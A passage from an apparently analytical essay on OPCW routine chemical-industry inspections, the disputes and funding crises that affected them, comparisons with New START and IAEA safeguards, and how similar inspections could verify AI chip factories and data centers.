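The OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) lists the industry inspections it completed each year since 2015. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The member states approved the plans for 2026 and 2027 in a budget decision (OPCW, 2025). A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

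| Year | Planned | Completed | Disputes and interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | — | About 1,700 in all | No US industry declaration until 2000; cash shortage in 2001–2002 |
| 2010 | — | 208 | |
| 2011 | — | — | Civil war begins in Syria |
| 2012 | — | 219 | |
| 2013 | — | — | Sarin attack near Damascus; Syria joins the Convention |
| 2014–2017 | 241 a year | 241 a year | Further chemical attacks in Syria |
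| 2018 | 241 | 241 | Salisbury poisoning; vote on identifying attackers in Syria |
| 2019 | 241 | 241 | Leak of the Douma assessment |
| 2020 | — | 82 | Pandemic; poisoning of Alexei Navalny |
| 2021 | — | 80 | Pandemic; Syria loses its vote |
| 2022 | — | 160 | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 2023 | — | 196 | Russia loses its Executive Council seat |
| 2024 | 200 | 200 | Tests find tear gas in samples from the front in Ukraine |
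| 2025 | 200 | 200 | More allegations from both sides in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 210 | 45 by 10 March | New accusation over Navalny's death; funding crisis |
| 2027 | 241 | | |

The OPCW carried out an estimated 1,700 industry inspections in its first 12 and a half years, from 1997 to 2009, or fewer than 140 a year. It carried out its 3,000th in August 2015, and roughly 1,250 of those 3,000 took place after 2009 if 2011 and 2013 resembled the years on either side of them. The earliest years were probably well below the 1997 to 2009 average. India received one industry inspection in 1997 and two in 1998, according to NACWC, compared with 25 in 2019. The worldwide total reached about 5,000 in early 2026.

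The OPCW has not yet returned to 241 inspections a year. Money is a better explanation for this than the war in Ukraine. The Secretariat had budgeted only 110 OCPF visits for 2022, down from 169 in 2018, and it drew the sites in November 2021, more than three months before the invasion. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, told the 2021 Conference that after a decade of inflation the OPCW could not maintain its activities on a frozen budget, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the meeting. The pandemic probably contributed too, since nobody knew in late 2021 how freely inspectors could travel the following year.

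The number of visits is also a poor measure of how thorough they were. Inspectors took samples during 11 industry inspections in 2015 and six in 2019. They took none in 2021 or 2022, although by 2022 the OPCW was making two-thirds as many visits as before the pandemic. They took samples once in 2023 and six times in 2024.

The visits may also have become less evenly spread. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 of the roughly 80 countries with sites open to inspection, slightly below the Executive Council's minimum target of half.

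### Totals by country

China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. That is about a tenth of all industry inspections the OPCW had carried out by then. India had received 393 by the end of November that year.

Comparable totals for the United States and Russia are missing. The gap matters most for Russia. The OPCW does not break down its yearly totals by country, so they don't show whether Russian plants received their usual share of visits after 2022. The Secretariat could have met its target by sending inspectors elsewhere.

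Some indirect evidence suggests that Russia still lets inspectors in. Between October 2025 and March 2026, an OPCW team visited a former chemical weapons factory in Russia that the government had converted to peaceful use. The Convention has separate rules for converted weapons factories, so this was not an industry inspection, but Russia did admit the team almost four years into the war.

### The disputes

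The Syrian dispute has lasted longest. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Convention within weeks, under pressure from the United States and Russia, but its declaration of its stockpile turned out to be incomplete. In March 2026 Arias said that 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declarations were still open. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in the previous year.

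Special missions, such as those in Syria, could have drawn inspectors away from factories. In 2024, they took up 820 inspector-days, compared with 2,223 for industry inspections. The OPCW still met its target of 200 industry inspections that year, though the special missions may have made it harder to plan for more.

Two events in 2018 divided the members further. In March, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter were found poisoned in Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In June, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's own fact-finders had reported only whether an attack had occurred and with what chemical. Russia and Syria opposed the change. Inspectors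 nevertheless completed all 241 industry inspections planned for 2018, and another 241 in 2019.

In August 2020 a Novichok nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Fifty-five members issued a joint statement on the case at the 2021 Conference. Members also suspended Syria's voting rights that year. Syria regained them in July 2026, after its change of government (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

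The disputes also changed how the OPCW approves its budget, which pays for industry inspections. In 2021 the Conference could not reach consensus and adopted the budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Daxue, the head of the Chinese delegation, complained in November 2025 that members were increasingly calling votes by default. A government that hopes to use the budget as leverage has reason to dislike this practice, but voting also allows inspections to go ahead when consensus fails.

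After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, each side accused the other of using chemicals as weapons. OPCW teams have made three technical visits to Ukraine, and laboratories found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the battlefield. The Convention allows police to use CS against rioters but forbids its use as a method of warfare. Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 diplomatic notes accusing Ukraine of using chemicals, according to its foreign ministry (RIA Novosti, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026). Russia also requested a technical visit in July 2025, and the legal and technical details were still under discussion in March 2026.

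In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. It kept its vote in the Conference, still had to accept inspections, and did not leave the Convention in response.

The accusations grew more serious in February 2026, when five European governments announced that Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias told them that any poison used to kill someone counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. On 10 March he reported that inspectors had completed 45 industry inspections since the start of the year. That was 21% of the year's plan with 19% of the year gone, slightly ahead of schedule.

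### Refused, delayed and relocated inspections

There appears to be no public case of a government refusing a routine industry inspection because of a political dispute. This is only moderate evidence that none has, because the OPCW's confidentiality rules could keep such a case secret.

The results of completed inspections in 2024 suggest that hosts were still cooperating at the plants inspectors reached. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties that year, so no host seriously restricted inspectors' access. Eleven of the 200 inspections led to an issue requiring further attention, and the OPCW asked for fuller declarations after 108. Inspectors also found that three OCPFs had been declared incorrectly and should not have been open to inspection. These are ordinary paperwork problems.

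The totals don't show visits that never started. If a government asked for a delay, or if fighting made a region unsafe, the Secretariat could inspect a plant in another country and still report a full year's work. It already moves visits between countries for ordinary reasons, such as the yearly limit on inspections in each country. The totals therefore don't show whether it has also moved some to avoid a confrontation, or whether it has inspected Ukrainian factories since the invasion.

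The clearest official warning came in March 2026, when Arias said that worsening security, rising travel costs and "operational restrictions in several States Parties" might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's industry inspections. He did not name the states or describe the restrictions, which could be as minor as closed airspace or as serious as a government withholding visas from inspectors. At the time, seven OPCW staff in Damascus were waiting until they could safely travel back to the Netherlands.

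### The late American declaration

The first long interruption affected only the United States. Every founding member had to declare its chemical industry within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force, by the end of May 1997. The United States declared its chemical weapons but not its commercial plants, because it had no law requiring companies to supply the data. Congress did not pass one until October 1998. The Commerce Department then took until the end of 1999 to issue the regulations, and companies had until 30 March 2000 to report. Inspectors began to visit American commercial plants later that year.

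For almost three years, the OPCW inspected chemical companies in other countries while their American competitors were exempt. Governments in those countries complained that this was unfair.

The delay also weakened checks on other members, because the Secretariat had no American figures to compare against their reported trade with the United States, one of the world's largest chemical markets.

The effect on the number of inspections is harder to judge, because the OPCW was new and would probably have started slowly even with full American cooperation. The delay mainly reduced the number of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants that inspectors could visit, since OCPF inspections were not due to begin until 2000. Other governments did not use the delay as a reason to abandon the system. The episode shows that routine inspections can survive the temporary absence of a major industrial power, at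 least when other countries expect it to join soon.

### The cash shortage of 2001–2002

The OPCW ran short of money in 2001. Member states had kept its budget tight while its costs rose, and many paid their contributions late. States that owned chemical weapons were also slow to reimburse it for verifying the destruction of those weapons. The OPCW therefore cut inspections, and industry inspections fell well below the number planned.

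The shortage became linked to a campaign to remove the Director-General, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat whom members had unanimously re-elected in 2000. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation's finances and acting without consulting its members. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was considering war.

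A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council in March 2002. The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003 an international tribunal that hears employment disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation.

The OPCW had already cut inspections in 2001, which suggests that the fall was caused by the lack of cash rather than the dispute over Bustani. But the two problems were partly connected, because governments that distrust a Director-General have less reason to pay promptly, and a shortage of money gives critics an argument for removing him. Inspections recovered under Bustani's successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, and had reached 208 a year by 2010.

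### The pandemic

The pandemic caused the largest measurable fall in industry inspections, from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. If the OPCW had kept to its 2019 pace, it would have carried out 320 more inspections in 2020 and 2021.

Inspectors gave priority to plants that handle scheduled chemicals, so the shift seen in India was probably part of a general policy. OCPFs received a little under half of all visits in 2021, down from 70% in 2018.

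Combining visits into one trip also became harder. The OPCW carried out 60 of these sequential inspections in 2019 but only 20 in 2020. The number recovered to 54 by 2024, when 12 of the trips covered more than one country. A closed border or cancelled flight can make a team on a combined trip miss two inspections instead of one.

### The funding crisis of 2026

The OPCW entered 2026 with little room for late payments. Its budget for the year was €82.9 million, with €80 million due from members' assessed contributions. When members approved the budget in November 2025, 32 of them were behind on earlier payments. Late contributions had already forced the Secretariat to withdraw €3 million from its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, during 2025, and it narrowly avoided a second withdrawal that November. In March 2026 Arias urged members that had not yet paid that year's contributions to do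 so before the delays put operations at risk.

By October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) had described US restrictions on funding for two international agencies whose work the State Department had said directly advanced American security. Five days after it appeared, Koblentz warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Because the restrictions covered more than one agency, they look more like a broader spending decision than an objection to factory inspections.

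Deutsch reports that on Friday 20 November, Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, emailed staff that the OPCW's largest contributor had not paid in full for 2026. About €20 million was missing when the annual Conference opened the following Monday.

The United States probably owed most of this, but not all. Its share under the United Nations scale is 22%, or about €17.6 million of the OPCW's contributions for the year. Even if it had paid nothing, other members must have owed at least about €2 million. The reserve could not cover the shortfall, because its target size is €8 million to €9 million, less than half the missing amount, and the Secretariat might not have had that much available.

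Dallafior set out two steps at the Conference:

- From 1 December, all units of the Secretariat were to suspend operational activities while they assessed the situation and revised their plans for 2027, RIA Novosti reported.
- From 1 January, the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations if the overdue money did not arrive very soon, because it might otherwise be unable to meet its financial obligations. This warning appears in Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

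#### Whether the pause covers industry inspections

Dallafior's reported remarks do not mention industry inspections by name, but the December pause very likely covered them. The order applied to every unit, and the OPCW's budget lists inspections and verification among its "operational programmes". An exemption for factory visits would have been notable, and none has been reported.

The pause may not have cancelled many visits. A plan of 210 inspections averages 17 or 18 a month, so a full month's pause would remove about that many if the Secretariat had spread the work evenly. The loss could be smaller if teams had finished most of the plan by the end of November. In 2025, however, inspectors carried out 46 visits between the Council's October session and the end of the year to meet their target. If the Secretariat had planned a similar rush for the end of 2026, the pause could have cancelled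 more visits.

A short pause would not save much money either. Inspectors are full-time employees, so the OPCW must keep paying them when they stay in The Hague. A pause saves mainly on flights, hotels and other mission costs. It makes more sense as a way to stop new spending while managers work out what they can afford.

Deutsch reports that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Under the budget decision, the Syria mission relies mainly on voluntary donations, plus €438,498 for 2026 left over from an earlier year, while industry inspections depend on the regular budget. A government could therefore stop its donations for Syria without directly affecting factory visits, but unpaid assessed contributions threaten both, because assessed contributions also fund the Secretariat's staff and offices.

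#### What happens in 2027

The members had provisionally approved €82 million and 241 industry inspections for 2027, which would have restored the 2019 level. They also agreed to reassess the OPCW's finances during 2026 and adjust the budget if necessary. It is not yet clear whether the November Conference changed either figure, or whether the United States has paid since. The 241 inspections remain only a plan until it pays, and a suspension from 1 January would stop them before any began.

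A late payment would not necessarily repair the damage. The OPCW cannot use money for a year's work if it arrives too late in that year, and such payments have historically made up most of its so-called cash surpluses. Members then decide how to use the surplus, and they put more than half of the €3.4 million from 2023 into physical security and cybersecurity. If the missing €20 million arrived in 2027, it could ease the shortage and refill the reserve, but inspectors would still have to fit any plants they had missed in December into that year's schedule.

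## Why routine inspections were disrupted less than other verification

In April 2018 the United States, France and Britain bombed a research centre near Damascus, although any of them could have requested a challenge inspection of it. Two months later, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention split over whether the OPCW should identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Inspectors still completed every industry inspection planned for that year.

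All of this happened under one treaty, with the same members and inspectorate. Features that routine and challenge inspections share, such as these, can't on their own explain why governments accept routine visits but have never requested a challenge inspection.

| | Routine industry inspections | Challenge inspections | Investigations in Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets them off | Technical Secretariat | A member that suspects another | Director-General, with Syria's consent; from 2018 also the Conference |
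| Who must accept them | All members | All members | Syria |
| Where inspectors go | Declared plants | Any site, declared or not | Attack sites, laboratories, military bases |
| Who sees the results | Host government; other members get general results | All members | All members, and often the public |
| Record | About 5,000 by early 2026 | None requested | Many missions, amid split votes |

Near-universal membership and reciprocal duties apply equally to routine and challenge inspections, so they can't explain why routine inspections were disrupted less. The lack of an accuser, the type of site and the secrecy of the results might explain it. None of this shows that routine inspections are useful, since governments may also tolerate visits that find little.

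### Visits without an accuser

If the lack of an accuser protected routine inspections, we would expect governments to avoid any procedure that requires them to name a suspicious site, even when the other obstacles are small. Syria provided a test of this in September 2013, when the Executive Council told the Secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme. The Council can block a challenge inspection but could not block one of these, though the Director-General could turn down an unwarranted request. According to Trapp, no government ever used this procedure. That fits the explanation, though governments may have been more afraid of an inspection that found nothing than of acting as the accuser.

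The OPCW also avoids accusing governments when routine problems come to light. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the members' initial declarations were still missing. According to Trapp, the OPCW treated such failures as gaps in implementation and offered governments help. It avoided the term "non-compliance" so as not to create political hostility. The American Chemical Society likewise describes routine inspections as "cooperative events" in which inspectors check declarations. A government that lets inspectors in is therefore more likely to face a request for corrections than a public dispute.

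The civilian nature of the plants explains less, since inspectors also spent years at weapons depots and destruction plants. If civilian status were decisive, political disputes should have disrupted inspections at these military sites more. In 2005, inspectors spent 15,519 inspector-days monitoring destruction at 13 sites, almost six times as many as on industry, according to Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, an assessment written shortly before the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2007. That work continued until 2023. Inspectors also still check the recovery and destruction of weapons that Japan abandoned in China, and the OPCW reported seven such inspections there between October 2025 and March 2026.

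Whether the government has declared the site seems to matter more. A government that declares a depot or a factory has accepted in advance that inspectors will come, and has had time to decide what they will see.

### Why nobody requested a challenge inspection

By 2007 the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violating the Convention, but it had not requested a challenge inspection in any of them. Tucker gives several reasons why governments hold back:

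- They may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request.
- Inspectors may find nothing, especially if the accuser does not know exactly where to look.
- The accused state can retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.
- The Executive Council may block the request as frivolous or abusive.
- A public confrontation may achieve less than private talks.

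Tucker also warned that the longer the procedure went unused, the higher the political barrier to using it would become. Trapp adds that governments feared a failed inspection in Syria could damage the procedure itself.

The 2018 bombing illustrates these fears. A week after the chlorine attack in Douma, the three governments fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that Paul Walker, an arms control specialist, asked why the United States did not have these sites inspected if it knew enough to choose them as targets.

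The inspection record at Barzah suggests one answer. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year. On the last visit before the bombing, in November 2017, inspectors found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and saw no prohibited activity. A challenge inspection with the same result would have undermined the case for bombing the building.

The earlier inspections, however, were not especially thorough. On 19 January 2017, the Secretariat told Syria that inspectors would arrive ten days later. Syria asked for a delay on security grounds, and they did not arrive until 25 February. They saw only part of the site, although the Council had called for access to every room. Greengarden suspects, without offering direct evidence, that Syria kept chlorine there, which a search for scheduled chemicals would not have detected.

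A challenge inspection would have given Syria less warning, since the accused state may learn which site will be inspected as little as 12 hours before inspectors land. But Syria could still have disputed the site's boundary and proposed a larger area, with more buildings in which to hide equipment. If the two sides had failed to agree within 72 hours of the inspectors reaching Syria's proposed boundary, that boundary would have become final. A host may delay access for up to 120 hours after notification, which is also the minimum notice for a routine visit to an OCPF. The main difference is that challenge inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

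Syria might also have called the request premature. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must try consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. That argument looks weak, because the Convention says that members should try to settle doubts among themselves whenever possible, but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection.

### What replaced challenge inspections in Syria

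In 2014 the Director-General instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to try to fill the gaps in Syria's declaration. The Executive Council endorsed both. This arrangement got inspectors into the country, but members had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference, so the teams' work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Trapp argues that this left the teams open to accusations of bias and poor procedure.

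Agreement among members broke down when investigators began to name those responsible. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The Conference then gave the OPCW the job of identifying those responsible, in the divided vote of June 2018.

The investigations did produce results. In January 2026 the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chemical weapon on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. But reaching that finding took more than nine years, and a new government helped the investigation after Assad fell in December 2024. Koblentz credits that government with important progress in dealing with the weapons Assad left behind.

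Evidence can be lost even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Assad's former programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors could examine only what may have been fragments of them.

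### Whether separate channels protected routine work

Avoiding challenge inspections may have protected routine ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a special list of inspectors for challenge inspections, but the Director-General draws it from the routine inspectorate. A government that had just been through a hostile search might have been less willing to welcome the same inspectors at its chemical plants. Retaliatory requests for challenge inspections could also have made every visit look suspicious.

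But there is little evidence that the routine system was so fragile. The Syrian investigations badly divided members, yet factory inspections continued at the planned rate in those years. A challenge inspection of a small country might have done no more damage than the Syrian investigations did. An inspection of Russia, China or the United States could have been far more disruptive, and nobody knows how those governments would have reacted.

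The harm from avoiding challenge inspections is easier to see. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but, by Trapp's account, did not formally pursue it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance. American suspicions about several countries were not formally tested either. A challenge inspection might not have settled these suspicions, since a determined host could obstruct it, but governments did not use the Convention's main tool for investigating undeclared sites.

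The Secretariat cannot make up for governments' caution. In March 2026 it was following allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, where the parties were holding talks under the Executive Council's supervision. Arias, then the Director-General, told the Council that the Secretariat had no authority to act there on its own initiative. This limit keeps inspectors from making accusations themselves, but a serious allegation can go uninvestigated if no government makes a well-supported request.

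Disputes about attacks largely stayed out of the factory inspections, as we would expect if separate channels helped. The one important exception was the shared budget. The OPCW's 2019 budget funded both industry inspections and the new team that would identify attackers in Syria. Iran proposed several amendments, which members voted down, and the budget passed by 99 votes to 27. If the Convention had required consensus, opponents of the Syrian investigations could have held up the money for factory visits. The American arrears that Deutsch reported in November 2026 also put both kinds of work at risk.

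Governments could therefore argue about serious violations in separate channels, but these channels did not give industry inspections their own money or, for the most part, their own staff.

### Membership, secrecy and trade

Broad membership helps explain why the system as a whole survived. Before 2000, American companies were not yet taking part, but inspections continued in other countries. In a treaty between two countries, the same absence would have ended half of the inspections and given the other country a reason to stop the rest.

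Reciprocity has a less consistent effect. It makes routine inspections easier for a government to defend at home, because competitors abroad face the same obligation. But it discourages governments from requesting challenge inspections, because the inspected state could retaliate.

It is harder to test whether hosts cooperated because they trusted the OPCW with their secrets. Inspectors completed every visit planned for 2019 despite the Douma leak that year, which suggests that this trust was not the only reason. But the leak revealed no company's secrets, so companies may not have seen it as a threat.

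Secrecy may also help because a government can correct a faulty declaration without a public argument, whereas every member receives the final report of a challenge inspection. But secrecy may make the routine system look less contentious than it is.

Trade is a better explanation for why a country stays in the Convention than for why it admits inspectors on a particular day, because the Convention's automatic trade restrictions apply to non-members, not to members that delay a visit. If trade were the main reason for cooperation, countries with large chemical exports should obstruct inspections less often than countries with small ones. Nobody outside the OPCW can check this, because the organization does not publish refusals or delays by country.

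### The case that the visits threatened little

A simpler, sceptical explanation is that governments let inspectors in because the inspectors were unlikely to find anything important. A state would not declare a secret weapons plant, and it would have days to prepare the plants it did declare. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 were at OCPFs, where inspectors have the fewest rights. They rarely take samples, and their software normally reveals only scheduled chemicals.

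The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in 2003 that the number of unscheduled chemicals that could cause serious harm as weapons had grown considerably. According to Tucker, they concluded that the inspection system, except perhaps for challenge inspections, "would at this moment not be capable of detecting such a violation".

Novichoks fit that warning closely. They date from the 1970s and 1980s, and a Russian chemist revealed their existence in 1991, before negotiators had finished the Convention, but most of them stayed off the Schedules. Russia would not acknowledge developing them, and some Western governments feared that listing them would reveal their structure to other states and to terrorists. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 only after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. Until then, a routine search for scheduled chemicals could have missed most of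 them even if an inspector had taken a sample from the right vessel.

The routine system also missed Syria's undeclared programme. Its scale became clearer only after Assad's fall, when the new authorities gave the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents and inspectors visited sites that Assad's government had never declared and industry inspections had never exposed. A sample from one of these sites contained a chemical warfare agent.

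If the sceptical explanation is right and governments accept inspections because the inspections are weak, they should resist attempts to strengthen them, and several did. Some members claimed that sampling at Schedule 2 plants was voluntary, although the Verification Annex makes it mandatory. India followed the United States in giving itself the right to keep samples from leaving the country. In 2003 Pakistan opposed putting more emphasis on OCPFs if this came at the expense of scheduled chemicals. That was a defensible view of priorities, but Tucker reports that 10% to 15% of OCPFs had flexible equipment that could make chemical weapons or their precursors.

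#### Replies to the sceptic

Routine inspectors had no right to search for undeclared weapons, so they can't fairly be blamed for failing to search a Syrian military base. This is a weaker defence of the system as a whole, because the negotiators had left undeclared sites to challenge inspections, which governments then chose not to use.

Deterrence is another possible benefit. Tucker, a critic of the system's gaps, thought violators would be unlikely to make weapons at Schedule 2 plants because inspectors watched them relatively closely. If he was right, inspections discouraged cheating at some of the most convenient sites. But the record would be just as clean if no government had wanted to misuse those plants, so the number of violations found doesn't show whether inspections deterred anyone.

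The evidence that inspections make declarations more accurate is better. Inspectors regularly find mistakes, which companies and governments then have to correct. These corrections give the OPCW a more reliable picture of the world's declared chemical industry, which would help it notice unusual changes.

Routine work also prepared the OPCW for emergencies by giving it trained inspectors, tested equipment and a network of laboratories. When the United Nations investigated the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, it borrowed many of the OPCW's procedures. Trapp calls the routine system the backbone of non-routine investigations, although that system covers weapons destruction as well as industry.

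The sceptic also has to explain why weak inspections sometimes fail to win support. American drug and biotechnology companies opposed visits under the Biological Weapons Convention even though they doubted that the visits would catch cheats. Chemical companies, by contrast, had helped write their own rules and expected routine visits to protect them from accusations, so the inspections' low risk may have mattered mainly in combination with those advantages.

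### New START and nuclear safeguards in Iran

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year without accusing it of a violation, but the inspectors worked for the rival government, which also chose the sites.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that sanctions and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

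Industry inspections faced the same pandemic and war as New START inspections, but their number largely recovered. The comparison suggests that avoiding accusations is not enough to protect inspections. New START had only two members, covered nuclear forces and relied on national inspectors. Any of these differences could have made it more vulnerable, and the comparison can't show which mattered most.

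Nuclear safeguards in Iran are closer to the chemical system in some ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs international inspectors, works under a treaty with nearly universal membership, and conducts routine inspections without requiring an accusation. The sites it inspects in Iran include facilities that the government declares to be civilian. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how whistleblowers revealed a secret Iranian programme, which led to United Nations sanctions. Iran later accepted extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew in 2018.

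Iran began reducing the IAEA's access in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the agency still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

Iran's case suggests that neutral inspectors, broad membership and civilian sites are not enough to keep inspections going. Routine inspectors there visited the same facilities that other governments suspected of supporting a weapons programme. In the chemical disputes, the accusations mostly concerned battlefields, poisonings, military bases and government laboratories, while industry inspectors visited commercial plants elsewhere. Routine chemical inspections may have lasted because they seldom involved the places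 in dispute.

The Iranian case also shows why worldwide totals can mislead. The IAEA kept inspecting nuclear sites in most other countries, so its system survived even though it lost access to some of the facilities that mattered most. The OPCW's yearly totals could hide a smaller failure of the same kind.

A more decisive test would be a routine visit to a commercial plant that another government had publicly accused of making chemical weapons. Admitting the inspectors as usual would support the view that neutral selection protects inspections even when the stakes are high, while refusing them would support the sceptic. There appears to be no public record of such a visit.

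## What routine inspections of chip plants and data centers would check

No international body inspects AI chip factories or data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that proposals for one were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April 2026. The closest existing practice is US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which hosts chemical inspections at most private US plants, also restricts exports of AI chips and can visit sites to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

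Researchers have nevertheless worked out much of what a treaty could require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It would ban the largest training runs (the computations that create AI models) but allow inference (running finished models for users). Such a ban goes far beyond routine inspection, but the draft contains the numbers that a declaration system would need.

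### From tonnes to chips

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit named after Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Governments would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which was about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. The table compares the draft's rules with those for chemical plants.

| Step | Chemical plants | AI compute under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
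| Declaration | Yearly; OCPFs report production in broad bands | Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips, updated at least every 90 days |
| Threshold | 200 tonnes a year for most OCPFs | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Transfers | Yearly totals for imports and exports of scheduled chemicals | At least 14 days' notice of each planned move, and approval |
| Choice of sites | By risk or weighted draw | Every declared cluster |
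| Presence on site | Visits of one to four days | Continuous |

The draft would also track new chips from the factories that make processors and memory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data center. Inspectors could use a version of the mass balance along this route. Suppose a packaging plant receives 10,000 processor dies (bare pieces of silicon), ships 9,000 finished chips, scraps 600 dies and has 400 left. The figures add up, but the plant could have sold some of the "scrap" as working chips. The draft addresses a similar problem with finished chips by counting broken ones as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

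So few factories make the most advanced AI chips that an inspectorate could keep staff at every one instead of choosing sites by lottery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number at fewer than 20, whereas the OPCW has had more than 4,000 OCPFs to choose from.

The workload of inspecting data centers depends on the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be more practical. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s. These figures date from 2023 and include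 data centers without AI chips, so they are only a rough guide.

At the 10-megawatt threshold, an inspectorate that carried out a few times as many inspections as the OPCW could visit every site each year. At 0.1 megawatts, it would have to select sites at random, perhaps weighted by the number of chips, the speed of the network between them and the time since the last visit. It should not copy the chemical limit of 20 visits per country, because most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China.

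The threshold would also have to keep falling. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the smallest cluster worth inspecting today had 10,000 chips, the equivalent after four years would have about 120. The chemical thresholds can stay fixed because a tonne of thiodiglycol yields no more mustard gas now than in 1997.

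### A visit to a data center

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an on-site check for American export control that would also suit a treaty. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will receive the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, photograph the equipment and write a report listing any discrepancies.

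Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the men prepared dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace equipment that had already left, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify the identity of their hosts, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and authenticate it using a secret key stored inside it.

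A government might want such visits to support three different claims:

| Claim | What a periodic visit can show | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are present | Strong evidence for the day of the visit | Cameras or location checks between visits |
| Nobody has an undeclared large cluster | Very little | Chip tracking from the factory, satellites, informants, challenge inspections |
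| The chips do only permitted work | Little, unless the site's equipment limits what the chips can do | Continuous monitoring or secure hardware |

### Whether the declared chips are there

Counting is the part of the chemical system that transfers best, because each chip is a separate object with its own serial number. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them (1%) are missing. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips.

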